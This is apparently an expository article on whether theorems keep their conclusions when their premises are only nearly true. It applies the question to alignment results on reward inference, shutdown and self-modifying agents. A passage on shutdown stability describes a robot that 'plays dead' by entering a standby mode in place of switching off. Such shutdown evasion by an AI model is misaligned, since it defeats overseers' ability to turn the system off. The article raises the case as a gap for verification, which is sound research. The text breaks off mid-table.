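# How far a theorem's conclusions survive when its assumptions are only approximately true

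## What a theorem tells us when its premises are only nearly true

A theorem establishes that a conclusion follows if certain premises hold. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have proved many theorems, including some about when an AI system will let a person switch it off. These theorems assume idealised conditions, such as an agent that always picks the best available action, a human who is never wrong about her own wishes, and a learner whose initial candidate models include the correct one. No machine or person meets such conditions exactly, so anyone who wants to rely on a theorem's conclusion has to ask how much of it still holds when the premises are only approximately true.

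A *premise* is a condition that a theorem assumes, stated so that we can ask whether a given system satisfies it. The *departure* is how far the system is from satisfying the premise exactly, according to a stated measure.

An ordinary proof does not show what happens to the conclusion when the premises are only nearly true. Uneasy Money's *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind* quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who described the use of proofs in mathematics as "the transmission of truth". If the premises are true, so is the conclusion. Popper thought the empirical sciences mostly use logic in the other direction, inferring from a false conclusion that a premise is false. With an idealised theorem, that inference adds little, because we already know that some premise is false of the real system. When the premises nearly hold, the conclusion may be nearly true or badly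 false, and finding out which takes more mathematics or a measurement.

### A quadratic equation with no room to spare

The equation x² − 2x + 1 = 0 has a real root, x = 1. If we add any positive amount δ to the constant, however small, the left side becomes (x − 1)² + δ, which is never less than δ, so the equation no longer has a real root.

The equation x² − 2x + 0.5 = 0 is less sensitive to changes in its constant. Its roots are about 0.293 and 1.707, and if the constant rises to 0.51, they move to 0.3 and 1.7. The roots stay real unless the constant rises by more than 0.5.

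A *knife-edge result* is one whose conclusion can fail completely under arbitrarily small departures from a premise. A *stable result* is one whose conclusion changes only a little when the departure is small enough. "The equation has a real root" is a knife-edge result when the constant is 1 and a stable result when the constant is 0.5. The *margin* is the threshold above which a departure can make the conclusion fail. It is zero when the constant is 1 and 0.5 when the constant is 0.5.

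A margin depends on which departures are allowed. Lowering the constant never removes a real root from either equation. But the margin of x² − 2x + 0.5 = 0 drops from 0.5 to about 0.26 if the coefficient 2 may shrink by as much as the constant grows.

The wording of the conclusion matters just as much. If "x² − 2x + 1 = 0 has a real root" is replaced with "some real x brings the left side within δ of zero", the claim still holds after δ is added to the constant, because the left side then equals δ at x = 1. *Every Measurement Has a Scale*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends replacing yes-or-no questions in general, such as whether a curve is a polynomial of degree 3, with quantitative ones. The reworded claim is weaker, because it does not guarantee that an actual root exists.

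### Where the question came from

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem held that a deduction from one rigorously true proposition to another is "of no use to the physicist" until someone also proves that the conclusion stays approximately right when the premise is only approximately true (quoted in Fletcher 2020, *The Principle of Stability*). His example came from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who in 1898 worked out the paths of a particle sliding without friction on a surface shaped like a bull's head, with the horns and ears stretched to infinity. Arbitrarily small changes in the particle's starting position or velocity can decide whether it stays in a bounded region forever or eventually shoots off. Even with better instruments, some stray paths still escape, only after more turns around a horn.

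Fletcher, a philosopher of science, turns Duhem's remark into a rule of inference. We may infer that the thing modelled has a property of the model only if all sufficiently similar models have that property too. Meeting this condition is necessary but does not by itself justify the inference. The rule also applies to each property separately. Some early theorists of dynamical systems went further and treated any unstable model as suspect. Fletcher sides with John Guckenheimer and Philip Holmes, who objected that a small perturbation may destroy some of a model's properties but not others, and that those that survive remain usable. Likewise, an alignment theorem whose conclusion fails under small changes to its assumptions can have a weaker conclusion that survives them, as the quadratic did.

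In 1940 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam asked when one can change a theorem's hypotheses "a little" and find the thesis still "true or approximately true", in the wording given in John Michael Rassias's *On the Ulam Problem for Euler Quadratic Mappings*. Donald Hyers gave a partial answer the next year, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability*. A function f is additive if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. Hyers proved that if the two sides never differ by more than ε, then exactly one additive function a satisfies |f(x) − a(x)| ≤ ε for every x. The error bound in the conclusion is the same as the one in the premise.

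Hyers proved this for Banach spaces (vector spaces with a notion of length and no missing limits), but the argument is short for ordinary numbers. Setting y = x in the premise shows that f(2x) differs from 2f(x) by at most ε, so f(2x)/2 differs from f(x) by at most ε/2. Replacing x with 2x and halving again shows that f(4x)/4 differs from f(2x)/2 by at most ε/4. The successive bounds ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … add up to ε, so the numbers f(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ converge to a limit a(x) within ε of f(x). Dividing by 2ⁿ also shrinks the failure of additivity towards zero, so a is exactly additive.

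Rounding to the nearest whole number is a simple example. Rounding 0.4 and 0.4 before adding them gives 0, while rounding their sum gives 1. The discrepancy never exceeds 1 for any two numbers, so Hyers's theorem implies that some additive function always stays within 1 of the rounded value. That function is a(x) = x, which is in fact never more than 0.5 away.

Themistocles Rassias later let the permitted error grow with the inputs, as θ(|x|^p + |y|^p) with p below 1, and further work covered every other exponent except p = 1. That case allows an error that is a fixed fraction of the size of the inputs, which many people would take to be the natural reading of "nearly additive". The function f(x) = θx ln|x|, with f(0) = 0 and θ > 0, shows why the result fails there. It misses additivity by at most 0.7θ(|x| + |y|), but f(x)/x grows without bound as x increases, so no additive function stays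 within any fixed multiple of |x| of f, however small θ is. Hyers's result therefore holds when the departure from additivity is measured as an absolute error, but its counterpart for relative error fails as soon as any error is allowed.

*A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, a 1956 paper by the economist Robert Solow, begins "All theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true." Solow called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend on it sensitively, and he asked that crucial assumptions, at least, be reasonably realistic. He was criticising the growth model associated with Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar. As he presented it, each unit of output takes a fixed amount of capital and a fixed amount of labour, and firms cannot substitute one for the other.

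Suppose such an economy saves 12% of its income and needs 4 units of capital for each unit of yearly output. Its capital can then grow at 12/4 = 3% a year. If the labour force also grows at 3%, an economy that starts in balance stays there. If the labour force grows at 3.1%, capital falls behind and the unemployment rate keeps rising. If it grows at 2.9%, idle capital piles up. Solow then dropped the assumption of fixed proportions. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard description of production in which firms can always substitute capital for labour or labour for capital, the economy settles where the ratio of capital to output equals the savings rate divided by the growth rate of labour. That ratio is 4 when labour grows at 3% and about 3.87 when it grows at 3.1%, and everybody is employed in both cases.

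Solow also sketched an economy with only limited room for substitution between capital and labour. It can absorb a range of labour growth rates, and the range widens as proportions become more variable. This range is effectively a margin. But removing a knife-edge may achieve little, since slight substitutability gives only a narrow range.

Halsmayer and Hoover (2013) argue in *Solow's Harrod* that Harrod himself assumed neither fixed proportions nor any production function in Solow's sense, and that he was writing about medium-run fluctuations much more than long-run growth. They trace the term "knife-edge" to Solow. Their objection is about what Harrod thought, and the fixed-proportions model has the property Solow described whether or not Harrod used that model.

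The mathematician Jacob Schwartz made the broadest complaint in his 1962 essay "The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics on Science". In the excerpts that Uneasy Money reprints, he objected to the "literal-mindedness" of mathematics. The textbook equation for the hydrogen atom approximates a fuller equation with relativistic effects, which itself approximates something fuller still. A physicist reads the textbook equation with the missing terms in mind, while a mathematician takes it as given. Schwartz also worried about the prestige of formulae, writing that "an absurdity in uniform is far more persuasive than an absurdity unclad". He concluded that physicists are right to dread precise argument, because an argument that convinces only when it is precise loses all its force once its assumptions change slightly.

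This is a fair warning about results that fail when their assumptions are slightly off, but it goes too far as a claim about precise arguments in general. Hyers's theorem is a counterexample, because its argument is precise and includes the imprecision explicitly as ε. Duhem had already said that this kind of mathematics of the approximate is more complete and more refined than ordinary mathematics, and often much harder.

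### The basic terms, with one example

Theorems about AI agents use terms from probability theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and feedback. A self-driving delivery cart can illustrate these terms. Each morning the cart takes either a short road or a long one. The short road gets it there on time with probability 0.95 on dry mornings and 0.50 on wet ones. The long road gets it there on time with probability 0.80 in any weather. One morning in ten is wet.

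The *reward* is the number the cart should make large. It is 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the cart does in each situation. The best policy here is "short road when dry, long road when wet". The *discount factor* sets how much future reward counts. With a factor of 0.95, tomorrow's reward counts 0.95 times as much as today's, the next day's 0.95² times, and so on, so a steady reward of 1 a day adds up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

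The best policy earns 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.935 a day on average, or 18.7 in discounted total. A cart that always takes the short road earns 0.905 a day, or 18.1. Its *regret*, the best policy's total minus its own, is 0.6. A policy is *ε-optimal* if its regret is at most ε, so "always short" is 0.6-optimal but not 0.5-optimal.

A cart might end up with that policy if its designer has it learn the chance of arriving on time from past trips, using only models in which that chance depends only on the road. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true function or model lies in the class that the learner searches. It fails here because the true chance also depends on the weather. The result is *misspecification*, which means that the assumed model differs from the true one. With plenty of data, the cart will estimate 0.905 for the short road, which is the correct average across mornings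 but not the true chance on any of them. Since 0.905 is higher than 0.80, the cart takes the short road even in the rain.

Two measures of the gap between probability distributions are common. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For the short road, the cart's model is 0.045 from the truth on dry mornings and 0.405 from it on wet ones. The *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) takes the logarithm of the ratio of true probability to model probability for each outcome, and averages it using the true probabilities. With natural logarithms, this is about 0.014 on dry mornings and 0.53 on wet ones. The two measures can differ greatly. A model that gives zero probability to being late on the short road in dry weather is only 0.05 from the truth in total variation, but its KL divergence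 is infinite because the cart is in fact late on one dry morning in twenty.

A *worst-case premise* must hold in every situation, while an *average-case premise* has to hold only on average over a stated distribution of situations. Suppose a theorem assumes that the cart's choice of road is as good as the best one. "Always short" misses the worst-case version of this premise by 0.30, the loss on a wet morning, and the average-case version by 0.03. The smaller figure applies only to this town's weather. Where half the mornings are wet, the same cart loses an average of 0.15 a day and its regret rises from 0.6 to 3. Tests on a sample of situations usually yield average-case figures, so they cannot on their own supply the figure needed for a theorem with a worst-case premise.

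### The order of the work

To assess how well an alignment theorem applies to a real system, we first list every premise, including those the proof uses implicitly, and choose a way to measure departures from each. We then look for a nearby counterexample. A counterexample at distance d shows that the margin is at most d, and counterexamples at arbitrarily small distances show that there is no margin, so we needn't try to prove stability. If we find none, we try to derive a bound that depends on the size of the error, as Hyers did. Numerical analysis offers condition numbers for this, which measure how much a problem can amplify a small relative error in its input. Control engineering offers stability margins, though John Doyle showed in 1978 that a standard kind of optimal controller has no guaranteed margin. We then measure how far the premise fails in a trained model and put that value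 into the bound. Sometimes the resulting bound is true but useless, such as an error probability below 1.7. Finally, we state the conclusion together with the measured departure and the margin.

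## Listing the premises and choosing how to measure departures from them

A theorem usually has more premises than its statement mentions, because its definitions contain some of them. Inverse reinforcement learning is an example. In this method, a program infers a reward function that would explain a person's behavior. Alignment researchers see it as a way to learn what people want without making them write it down. Two groups have studied what happens when the method's premises are only nearly true, and their conclusions sound opposite, partly because they measured departures from the premises differently.

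### What the learner assumes about the person

Suppose a human courier drives the delivery cart's route. Her reward, like the cart's, is 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one. The short road is therefore worth 0.15 more to her than the long one on dry mornings and 0.30 less on wet mornings. The learner observes only how often she takes each road. To infer her values from these frequencies, it needs a *behavioural model*, a rule that predicts a policy from a reward function. Most algorithms use one of three such models, which Skalse and Abate (2023) compare in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

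Under the *optimal* model, the courier always takes the best road, short when dry and long when wet.

Under the *Boltzmann-rational* model, she chooses action a in situation s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward she would collect by taking a now and acting perfectly from then on, and β sets how reliably she picks the better action. With β = 10, she takes the short road on 82% of dry mornings and the long road on 95% of wet ones.

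Under the *causal-entropy-maximising* model, she follows the policy with the highest expected discounted total of reward plus α times the entropy (randomness) of her choice at each step. With α = 0.1 this also gives 82% and 95%, because the road she takes today has no effect on tomorrow. The two noisy models differ when choices have lasting effects, because a Boltzmann-rational person rates each action as if she will make no later mistakes, whereas a causal-entropy maximiser allows for her own later randomness and may give up some reward to keep more options open.

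Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, state a guarantee for both noisy models. If the model is exactly right, the learner ends up with a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the person's own. We can find the unstated premises of such a guarantee by asking what we would have to know to compute each term. For instance, Q depends on a discount factor and on the probabilities of moving from one situation to another.

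| Premise | Where it enters | One way to measure a departure |
|---|---|---|
| The courier has one fixed reward function | The set-up | How far her choices drift over the months |
| Her choices depend only on the current situation | The definition of a policy | How much yesterday's events help to predict today's choice |
| Her choices follow the assumed model | The guarantee itself | KL divergence between her choice probabilities and the predicted ones |
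| She discounts the future as the learner assumes | The definition of Q | Difference between the discount factors |
| She believes what the learner assumes about the roads | The definition of Q | Total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities |
| The learner knows her exact choice probabilities | The learner's input | Sampling error in the observed frequencies |
| Her reward function is among the candidates | The set the learner searches | Distance to the nearest candidate |
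| The learned reward will guide action in the same environment | The ranking of policies | Difference between the two environments |

### When two reward functions are close

We also need a distance for the conclusion. The obvious choice, the Euclidean distance between reward functions treated as lists of numbers, is a poor guide to behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a reward function that is far from the original but ranks policies in the same order. A courier who values punctuality at 0.001 is very close to one who values lateness at 0.001, although they rank all policies in opposite orders.

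In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate used yes-or-no standards instead of distances. The strict standard requires the learned reward to rank all policies correctly, and the lenient one requires only that it have the right optimal policies. Under the strict standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong β. If the courier's β is 10 and we assume 5, every inferred advantage is twice its true size, which doesn't change the ranking. The causal-entropy model tolerates only a wrong α. Under the lenient standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any behavior that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. The optimal model tolerates no error under either standard.

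A learned reward can identify the best policy and still rank other policies wrongly. Suppose the courier is careless in the rain, so that her β drops to 2 on wet mornings and she takes the long road on only 65% of them. A learner that assumes β = 10 throughout will infer that the short road is 0.06 worse in the wet, instead of 0.30 worse. The learned reward still identifies the best policy, but it ranks "always short" above a policy of taking the short road on 90% of dry mornings and the long road on every wet one, even though the second policy arrives on time more often (92% of the time, against 90.5%).

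A yes-or-no standard treats this slip the same as a complete reversal. For 2024, Skalse and Abate switched to a distance called STARC, which ignores three kinds of change that never affect the ranking of policies:

- multiplying all rewards by a positive constant;
- *potential shaping*, which pays reward early and takes back a correspondingly larger amount later, so that discounting cancels the two;
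- redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes while keeping its expected reward the same.

To compute the STARC distance between two reward functions, we replace each with the smallest reward function that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, then scale it to length 1. STARC is half the Euclidean distance between the results. It is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. The regret from optimising one reward function when the other is the true one is at most a constant times this distance.

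For the courier, the procedure reduces to comparing the directions of two vectors. Her true advantages for the short road are (0.15, −0.30) on dry and wet mornings, and the learner that misread her carelessness infers (0.15, −0.06). The STARC distance is 0.36, which is large for a reward function whose best policy is correct, partly because STARC weights wet and dry mornings equally here, although only one morning in ten is wet.

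The better-known distance EPIC would not work here, because redistribution among outcomes can bring it arbitrarily close to its maximum of 1. All three behavioural models predict the same behaviour before and after such a redistribution, so they would fail under EPIC even when they are exactly right.

Skalse and Abate use STARC to identify exactly which errors the noisy models tolerate. The inferred reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the truth if and only if the person behaves just as the model predicts for someone whose reward function is within ε of her own. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can therefore tolerate a courier who acts like a Boltzmann-rational courier with a slightly different reward function. Skalse and Abate admit that this condition is hard to interpret, so they also analyse particular errors.

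### Small errors in behaviour, discounting and dynamics

When the learner sees a slightly inaccurate policy, Skalse and Abate measure the error by the Euclidean distance between the true and observed tables of action probabilities, or by any distance that is small whenever this one is. They prove that a behavioural model tolerates small errors of this kind only if it assigns clearly different policies to clearly different reward functions. No continuous model does this, so neither of the noisy models, which are both continuous, tolerates such errors.

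The counterexamples are people who hardly care about the outcome. If the short road is worth 0.001 more to a courier on dry mornings and β is 10, she takes it 50.25% of the time, while a courier with exactly opposite preferences takes it 49.75% of the time. Their policies are almost the same, but their reward functions are at STARC distance 1. Requiring reward functions to have some minimum size does not exclude such cases, because adding a large constant to every reward makes the function large but leaves the preferences just as weak.

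The theorem is about a model's behaviour over a whole set of reward functions, so the inference for a particular person can still tolerate some error. For our original courier, with advantages of 0.15 and −0.30, an error of one percentage point in each of the two frequencies moves the inferred reward by a STARC distance of at most about 0.024.

A wrong discount factor causes a different problem. Suppose a walker can go straight home for a reward of 1, or go past a shop for a reward of 0 on the first leg and 2 on the second. Her discount factor is 0.94 per leg, so the shop route is worth 0.94 × 2 = 1.88 and she prefers it. A second walker has the same discount factor and the same reward for going straight home, but he gets 94 on the first leg of the shop route and −98 on the second. The shop route is worth 94 − 0.94 × 98 = 1.88 to him too, so he behaves exactly as she does under any of the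 three models.

A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 cannot tell her reward function from his. If we then plan with 0.95, the shop route is worth 1.90 under her reward function and 0.90 under his, so the two functions rank the routes in opposite orders. Any reward function the learner infers must be at least 0.5 from one of them. In 2023, Skalse and Abate supposed that nearly right parameters would give similar rankings. They later proved that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible for any two unequal discount factors, however close, in any environment where actions make a difference.

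Wrong beliefs about the environment do the same. Suppose the person thinks an action has a 50% chance of leading to outcome A and otherwise leads to B, while the learner puts the chance of A at 51%. If the reward is 100 for A and −100 for B, the action's expected reward is 0 by her beliefs and 2 by the learner's. If the rewards are swapped, it is still 0 by her beliefs but −2 by the learner's. She behaves the same way in both cases, but the learner's planner would seek out the action in the first and avoid it in the second.

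Both constructions rely on large rewards that almost cancel. In the walkers' example, the reward given early and later taken back must exceed 90 to reverse the ranking when the discount factors differ by 0.01, and 900 when they differ by 0.001. Someone whose rewards are all similar in size to her preferences is therefore not a counterexample when the parameters are nearly right. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such pairs from the candidates might restore a guarantee, but we would then have to know that the true reward function is still among the remaining candidates.

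### A more hopeful result with different distances

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, describe a reward function by a list of parameters θ and measure its error by the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred and true parameters. They prefer this to a distance based on performance because we may want to use a learned reward in unfamiliar environments, and some environment will amplify even a small disagreement.

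Hong and colleagues measure errors in the behavioural model with two versions of KL divergence. The worst-case version takes the largest divergence over all situations and all possible reward parameters. The weighted version averages the divergence over the situations that the person actually visits, at her true reward. They use the worst-case version for their negative result and the weighted version for their positive one. This is good practice in general, because a counterexample is more damaging if the departure is tiny even by a strict measure, and a guarantee is more useful if it only requires the departure to be small by a lenient measure.

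The negative result applies when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any record of actions and any ε above zero, there is a possible person who is within ε of the model in the worst-case sense and for whom each recorded action was the most likely one, yet the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The proof changes her probabilities only in narrow spikes at the recorded actions. These spikes have little effect on the KL divergence because they cover so few of the infinitely many possible actions, but the inference depends entirely on the recorded ones. Hong and colleagues rightly consider this contrived, because a real person's quirks do not depend on which of her actions a researcher recorded.

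Their positive result needs an extra condition, *strong log-concavity*. The logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards at a rate of at least some c > 0 in every direction. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the weighted KL divergence.

For example, suppose someone points at a target, and her aim is normally distributed around it with variance 1. The learner wrongly assumes that she points 0.2 too far to the right on average, so it places the target 0.2 too far to the left. Here c is 1 and the KL divergence is 0.02, so the bound is 0.04, which equals the squared error. Because the bound applies to the squared error, dividing the KL divergence by 100 divides the bound on the error itself by only 10.

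Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the environment. The bound is proportional to the size of the mistake, but the multiplier can be very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the bound is about 33. By comparison, the cart's badly wrong model of wet mornings had a KL divergence of only 0.53.

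Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In three small gridworlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or discounted the future too steeply. In the game Lunar Lander, simulated pilots misjudged their thrusters or were still learning to fly. They also recorded 10 people playing a version of the game, trained a policy to imitate them, and gave the learner a series of models that changed gradually from near-optimal play to this imitation. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the models improved, and small errors in the model never caused large ones in the reward.

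However, each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, either the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad, so pairs like the two walkers could not arise. In the experiment with human data, the last model in the series was the imitation policy itself, so the error was bound to end up small. The experiment does show that the error became small without sudden jumps.

Larger departures can do real harm. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rationality made reward inference much worse. The effect was much larger than the differences between human biases when the learner knew which bias it faced. In one of their gridworlds, a short-sighted person sees only the nearer of two rewards and heads for it. A learner that assumes she can see both concludes that the nearer one cannot be much less valuable to her.

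### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The walkers violate the conditions of Hong and colleagues' theorem. Their reward functions differ, but every action has the same probability under both. The log-probabilities stay constant as we move from one function to the other, so no positive c exists. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which excludes such pairs. Their bounds show that a slightly wrong discount factor changes behaviour only slightly when rewards are bounded. Inferring similar rewards from similar behaviour requires log-concavity, and this inference fails in Skalse and Abate's theorems, where every reward function may be a candidate.

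The choice of distance explains the rest. A learner might confuse a courier who values the short road at 0.001 with one who values it at −0.001. The squared error, which Hong and colleagues use, is 0.000004, while the STARC distance is the largest possible. STARC is the better measure if a machine will optimise the learned reward, because the policy that maximises a tiny reward also maximises that reward multiplied by a million.

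Skalse and Abate rightly complain that log-concavity is an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which it fails, and they warn that relying on the bound there could lead to catastrophically bad inferences. Their theorem is most useful when we already know the form of the reward and need to estimate only a few numbers, since we can then check the curvature, but it offers little when we know nothing about what the person wants.

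### Errors measured in bits

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when we can translate one mind's concepts into another's. A *latent* is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin. A latent *mediates* between observations if the observations are independent of each other once we know the latent, and it is *redundant* if each observation alone determines it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any mediating latent determines any redundant one. So if two agents make the same predictions and one has a latent with both properties, that latent is a function of any mediating latent the other uses.

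Real latents satisfy these conditions only approximately, so the theorem allows for errors. The mediation error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which the observations are independent given the latent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty (entropy) about the latent that remains after one observation. This entropy is also a KL divergence. Both errors are measured in bits, as is the error in the conclusion.

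Wentworth and Lorell do not argue for KL divergence in the paper, but their proofs show why it is convenient. The divergence between two joint distributions is a sum of nonnegative terms, one for each variable given the earlier ones. When a proof combines several premises, we can therefore add up their errors.

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Every bias is equally likely beforehand. One batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The batches are exactly independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

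Large batches are essential here. If each batch were a single flip, the two would agree with probability 2/3, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty, and the bound would be 1.84 bits. A yes-or-no quantity never has more than 1 bit of entropy, so this bound would be true but uninformative.

The error bound also grows with the number of observations, because the proof adds a redundancy error for each one. Wentworth and Lorell discuss 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. One roll reveals very little about the bias, so they use a weaker kind of redundancy, in which any 999 of the rolls give about the same estimate. They call the resulting bound "quite poor" because of this growth.

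To fix this, they treat the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another. Each block alone gives a good estimate, the blocks are still independent given the bias, and the sum includes only two redundancy errors. They expect a much better bound but do not calculate it. If the bound grows in proportion to the number of observations, the blocks give a better bound as long as the error per block is less than 500 times the error per roll.

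KL divergence was a worse choice for a related claim. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) started with a latent variable that can be predicted almost as well from either of two observations as from both. They argued that replacing it with a random draw based on only one of the observations would give a new variable nearly as redundant as the original. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw while working through a larger proof that used this step. With Lorell's help, they constructed counterexamples in which the error is unbounded.

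Lorell (2025) then proved the claim with a different measure in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. Jensen-Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their midpoint. Under this measure, each of the new variable's errors is at most five times the sum of the old variable's three errors, two for redundancy and one for mediation.

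A commenter on Lorell's post suggested that KL divergence fails because it averages over the first distribution, so it gives little weight to outcomes that are rare there, even if they are common in the second. Resampling changes which distribution we average over. Suppose an outcome has probability one in a million under P and 0.1 under Q. The KL divergence is about 0.11 when we average over P and 1.06 when we average over Q. As the probability under P shrinks towards zero, the first figure hardly changes while the second grows without limit.

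The theorems in *Natural Latents* do not depend on the resampling claim. The larger proof did, and Harwood and Gillen have not managed to repair it. That proof was meant to show that if an approximate natural latent exists, there is also one that the observations nearly determine, with errors larger by only a modest factor. The largest ratio of errors they have found numerically is about 1.82, so they think the conjecture is true.

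### Common mistakes

We can easily choose a distance that nobody can measure. Computing Hong and colleagues' worst-case divergence requires knowing what a person would do if she wanted something else. Their weighted version requires her true reward function, which is what we are trying to find out. Choice frequencies are observable, but estimating them precisely can take a long time. For a standard error of one percentage point, we would need to watch our original courier on about 1,500 dry mornings and 450 wet ones. If one morning in ten is wet, observing the 450 wet ones would take more than twelve years.

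Another mistake is to measure an average when the proof needs a worst case. When the courier is careless in the rain, the KL divergence between her behaviour and the model's prediction is 0.46 on wet mornings and zero on dry ones, for an average of 0.046. Even with this small average, the inferred reward is a STARC distance of 0.36 from the truth. If a proof requires the model to be accurate in every situation, we have to use 0.46. Sometimes we can weaken the premise instead. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true reward function belongs to some set with 99% probability, the learner always picks from that set, and the guarantee holds for every reward function in it, then the inferred reward is close to the truth with at least 99% probability.

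A distance can also fail to reflect what an agent will do with the result. Euclidean distance between reward functions has this fault, and even STARC is reliable only for the environment we compute it in. In a gridworld based on one of Skalse and Abate's examples, the floor is slippery, so a step to the right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both give the opposite rewards for the mirror-image moves to the left, and 0 for moving straight up or down. Their STARC distance is 0 on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes where the agent intends, it is 1, and a robot that optimises the wrong reward function will walk left when it should walk right.

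## Finding out whether a small departure destroys the conclusion

Once we have a list of premises and a distance for each, we relax one premise, keep the others exact, and look for a case in which the conclusion fails. Relaxing them one at a time lets us see which one caused the failure. To get a counterexample at every positive distance, we usually need a construction with an adjustable parameter, like the δ we added to x² − 2x + 1. If every such construction stops giving counterexamples below some distance, the reason is often the start of a proof of stability. Errors that are harmless alone may together make the conclusion fail, so we check combinations afterwards.

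A family of counterexamples can prove that a small departure destroys the conclusion, but real systems may look nothing like the counterexamples. The people in Hong and colleagues' negative result, for example, are contrived. So we also need to find out how special a counterexample is. One way is to perturb it at random and check whether the conclusion holds again, as computer scientists do with hard instances of a problem.

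### Structural stability

Dynamical systems theory, the study of how things change over time, has had a precise version of this test since 1937, when Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced "rough systems", now called *structurally stable*. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its law of motion preserves the overall pattern of its trajectories. This means we can stretch and squeeze the old picture, without tearing it, until every old trajectory lies on a new one and runs in the same direction. Resting points may move, but their number stays the same.

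Suppose a point moves along a line with velocity x² − 2x + 1. It rests at x = 1 and moves right from everywhere else. If the constant term rises to 1.01, there is no resting point, and if it falls to 0.99, there are two, at 0.9 and 1.1. With a constant term of 0.5, there are two resting points, and a small change only shifts them because the velocity curve crosses zero at an angle there. With the original constant term of 1, the curve touches zero at x = 1 without crossing it.

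"Small" here means small in slope as well as in value, because otherwise almost no system would be structurally stable. For example, a particle on a line whose velocity at position x is −x has one resting point, at 0. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) changes the velocity by at most 0.01, but it gives the particle seven resting points, because the slope of the added term reaches 10.

In one dimension, unstable systems are exceptions, because an arbitrarily small change can turn any of them into a stable one. Rahman and Blackmore (2023) prove this with little more than calculus in *The One-dimensional Version of Peixoto's Structural Stability Theorem*. Stephen Smale hoped that the same would hold in general, but he found systems in higher dimensions that no small change makes stable.

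Alignment researchers borrow the idea of perturbing the system itself rather than its starting point. They usually ask whether one property survives, such as an agent shutting down, and don't require all of the system's behaviour to survive. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, start from an environment in which every policy within ε of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They compare environments with a *bisimulation metric*, which counts two states as close if the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close. They prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided that it does not "play dead".

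Without that proviso, the result can fail under arbitrarily small departures from its assumptions. Suppose a robot earns nothing after it switches off, and we add a standby mode that also earns nothing but in which each action has a probability δ of waking it. When δ is tiny, standby is very close to shutdown in the bisimulation metric. A robot that always goes into standby instead of switching off loses almost no reward, yet it never shuts down. This counterexample exists for every δ above zero, and it is realistic, since many machines have a standby mode. The proviso therefore excludes a behaviour that an overseer would particularly want to catch, and somebody has to verify separately that the proviso holds.

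### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can change its own program might make it worse. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that this ability is harmless for a perfectly rational agent. At each step of their model, the agent chooses an action and the policy it will use at the next step. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 per step, with discount factor γ, and the rewriting itself affects neither the utility nor the world. If the agent always maximises expected discounted utility, restoring its original policy at any later time would not change that expected utility. Choosing a worse policy would lower expected utility, so a perfect maximiser has no reason to do it.

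*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes perfect rationality in four ways. It measures the damage at time t as the best value still attainable from then on minus the value the agent will actually get, without discounting this difference back to the start.

| What is imperfect | Definition | Largest loss of future value at time t | With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01 |
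|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's choices | Expected discounted utility at the start is within ε of the best | The smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at first, all 20 from step 150 |
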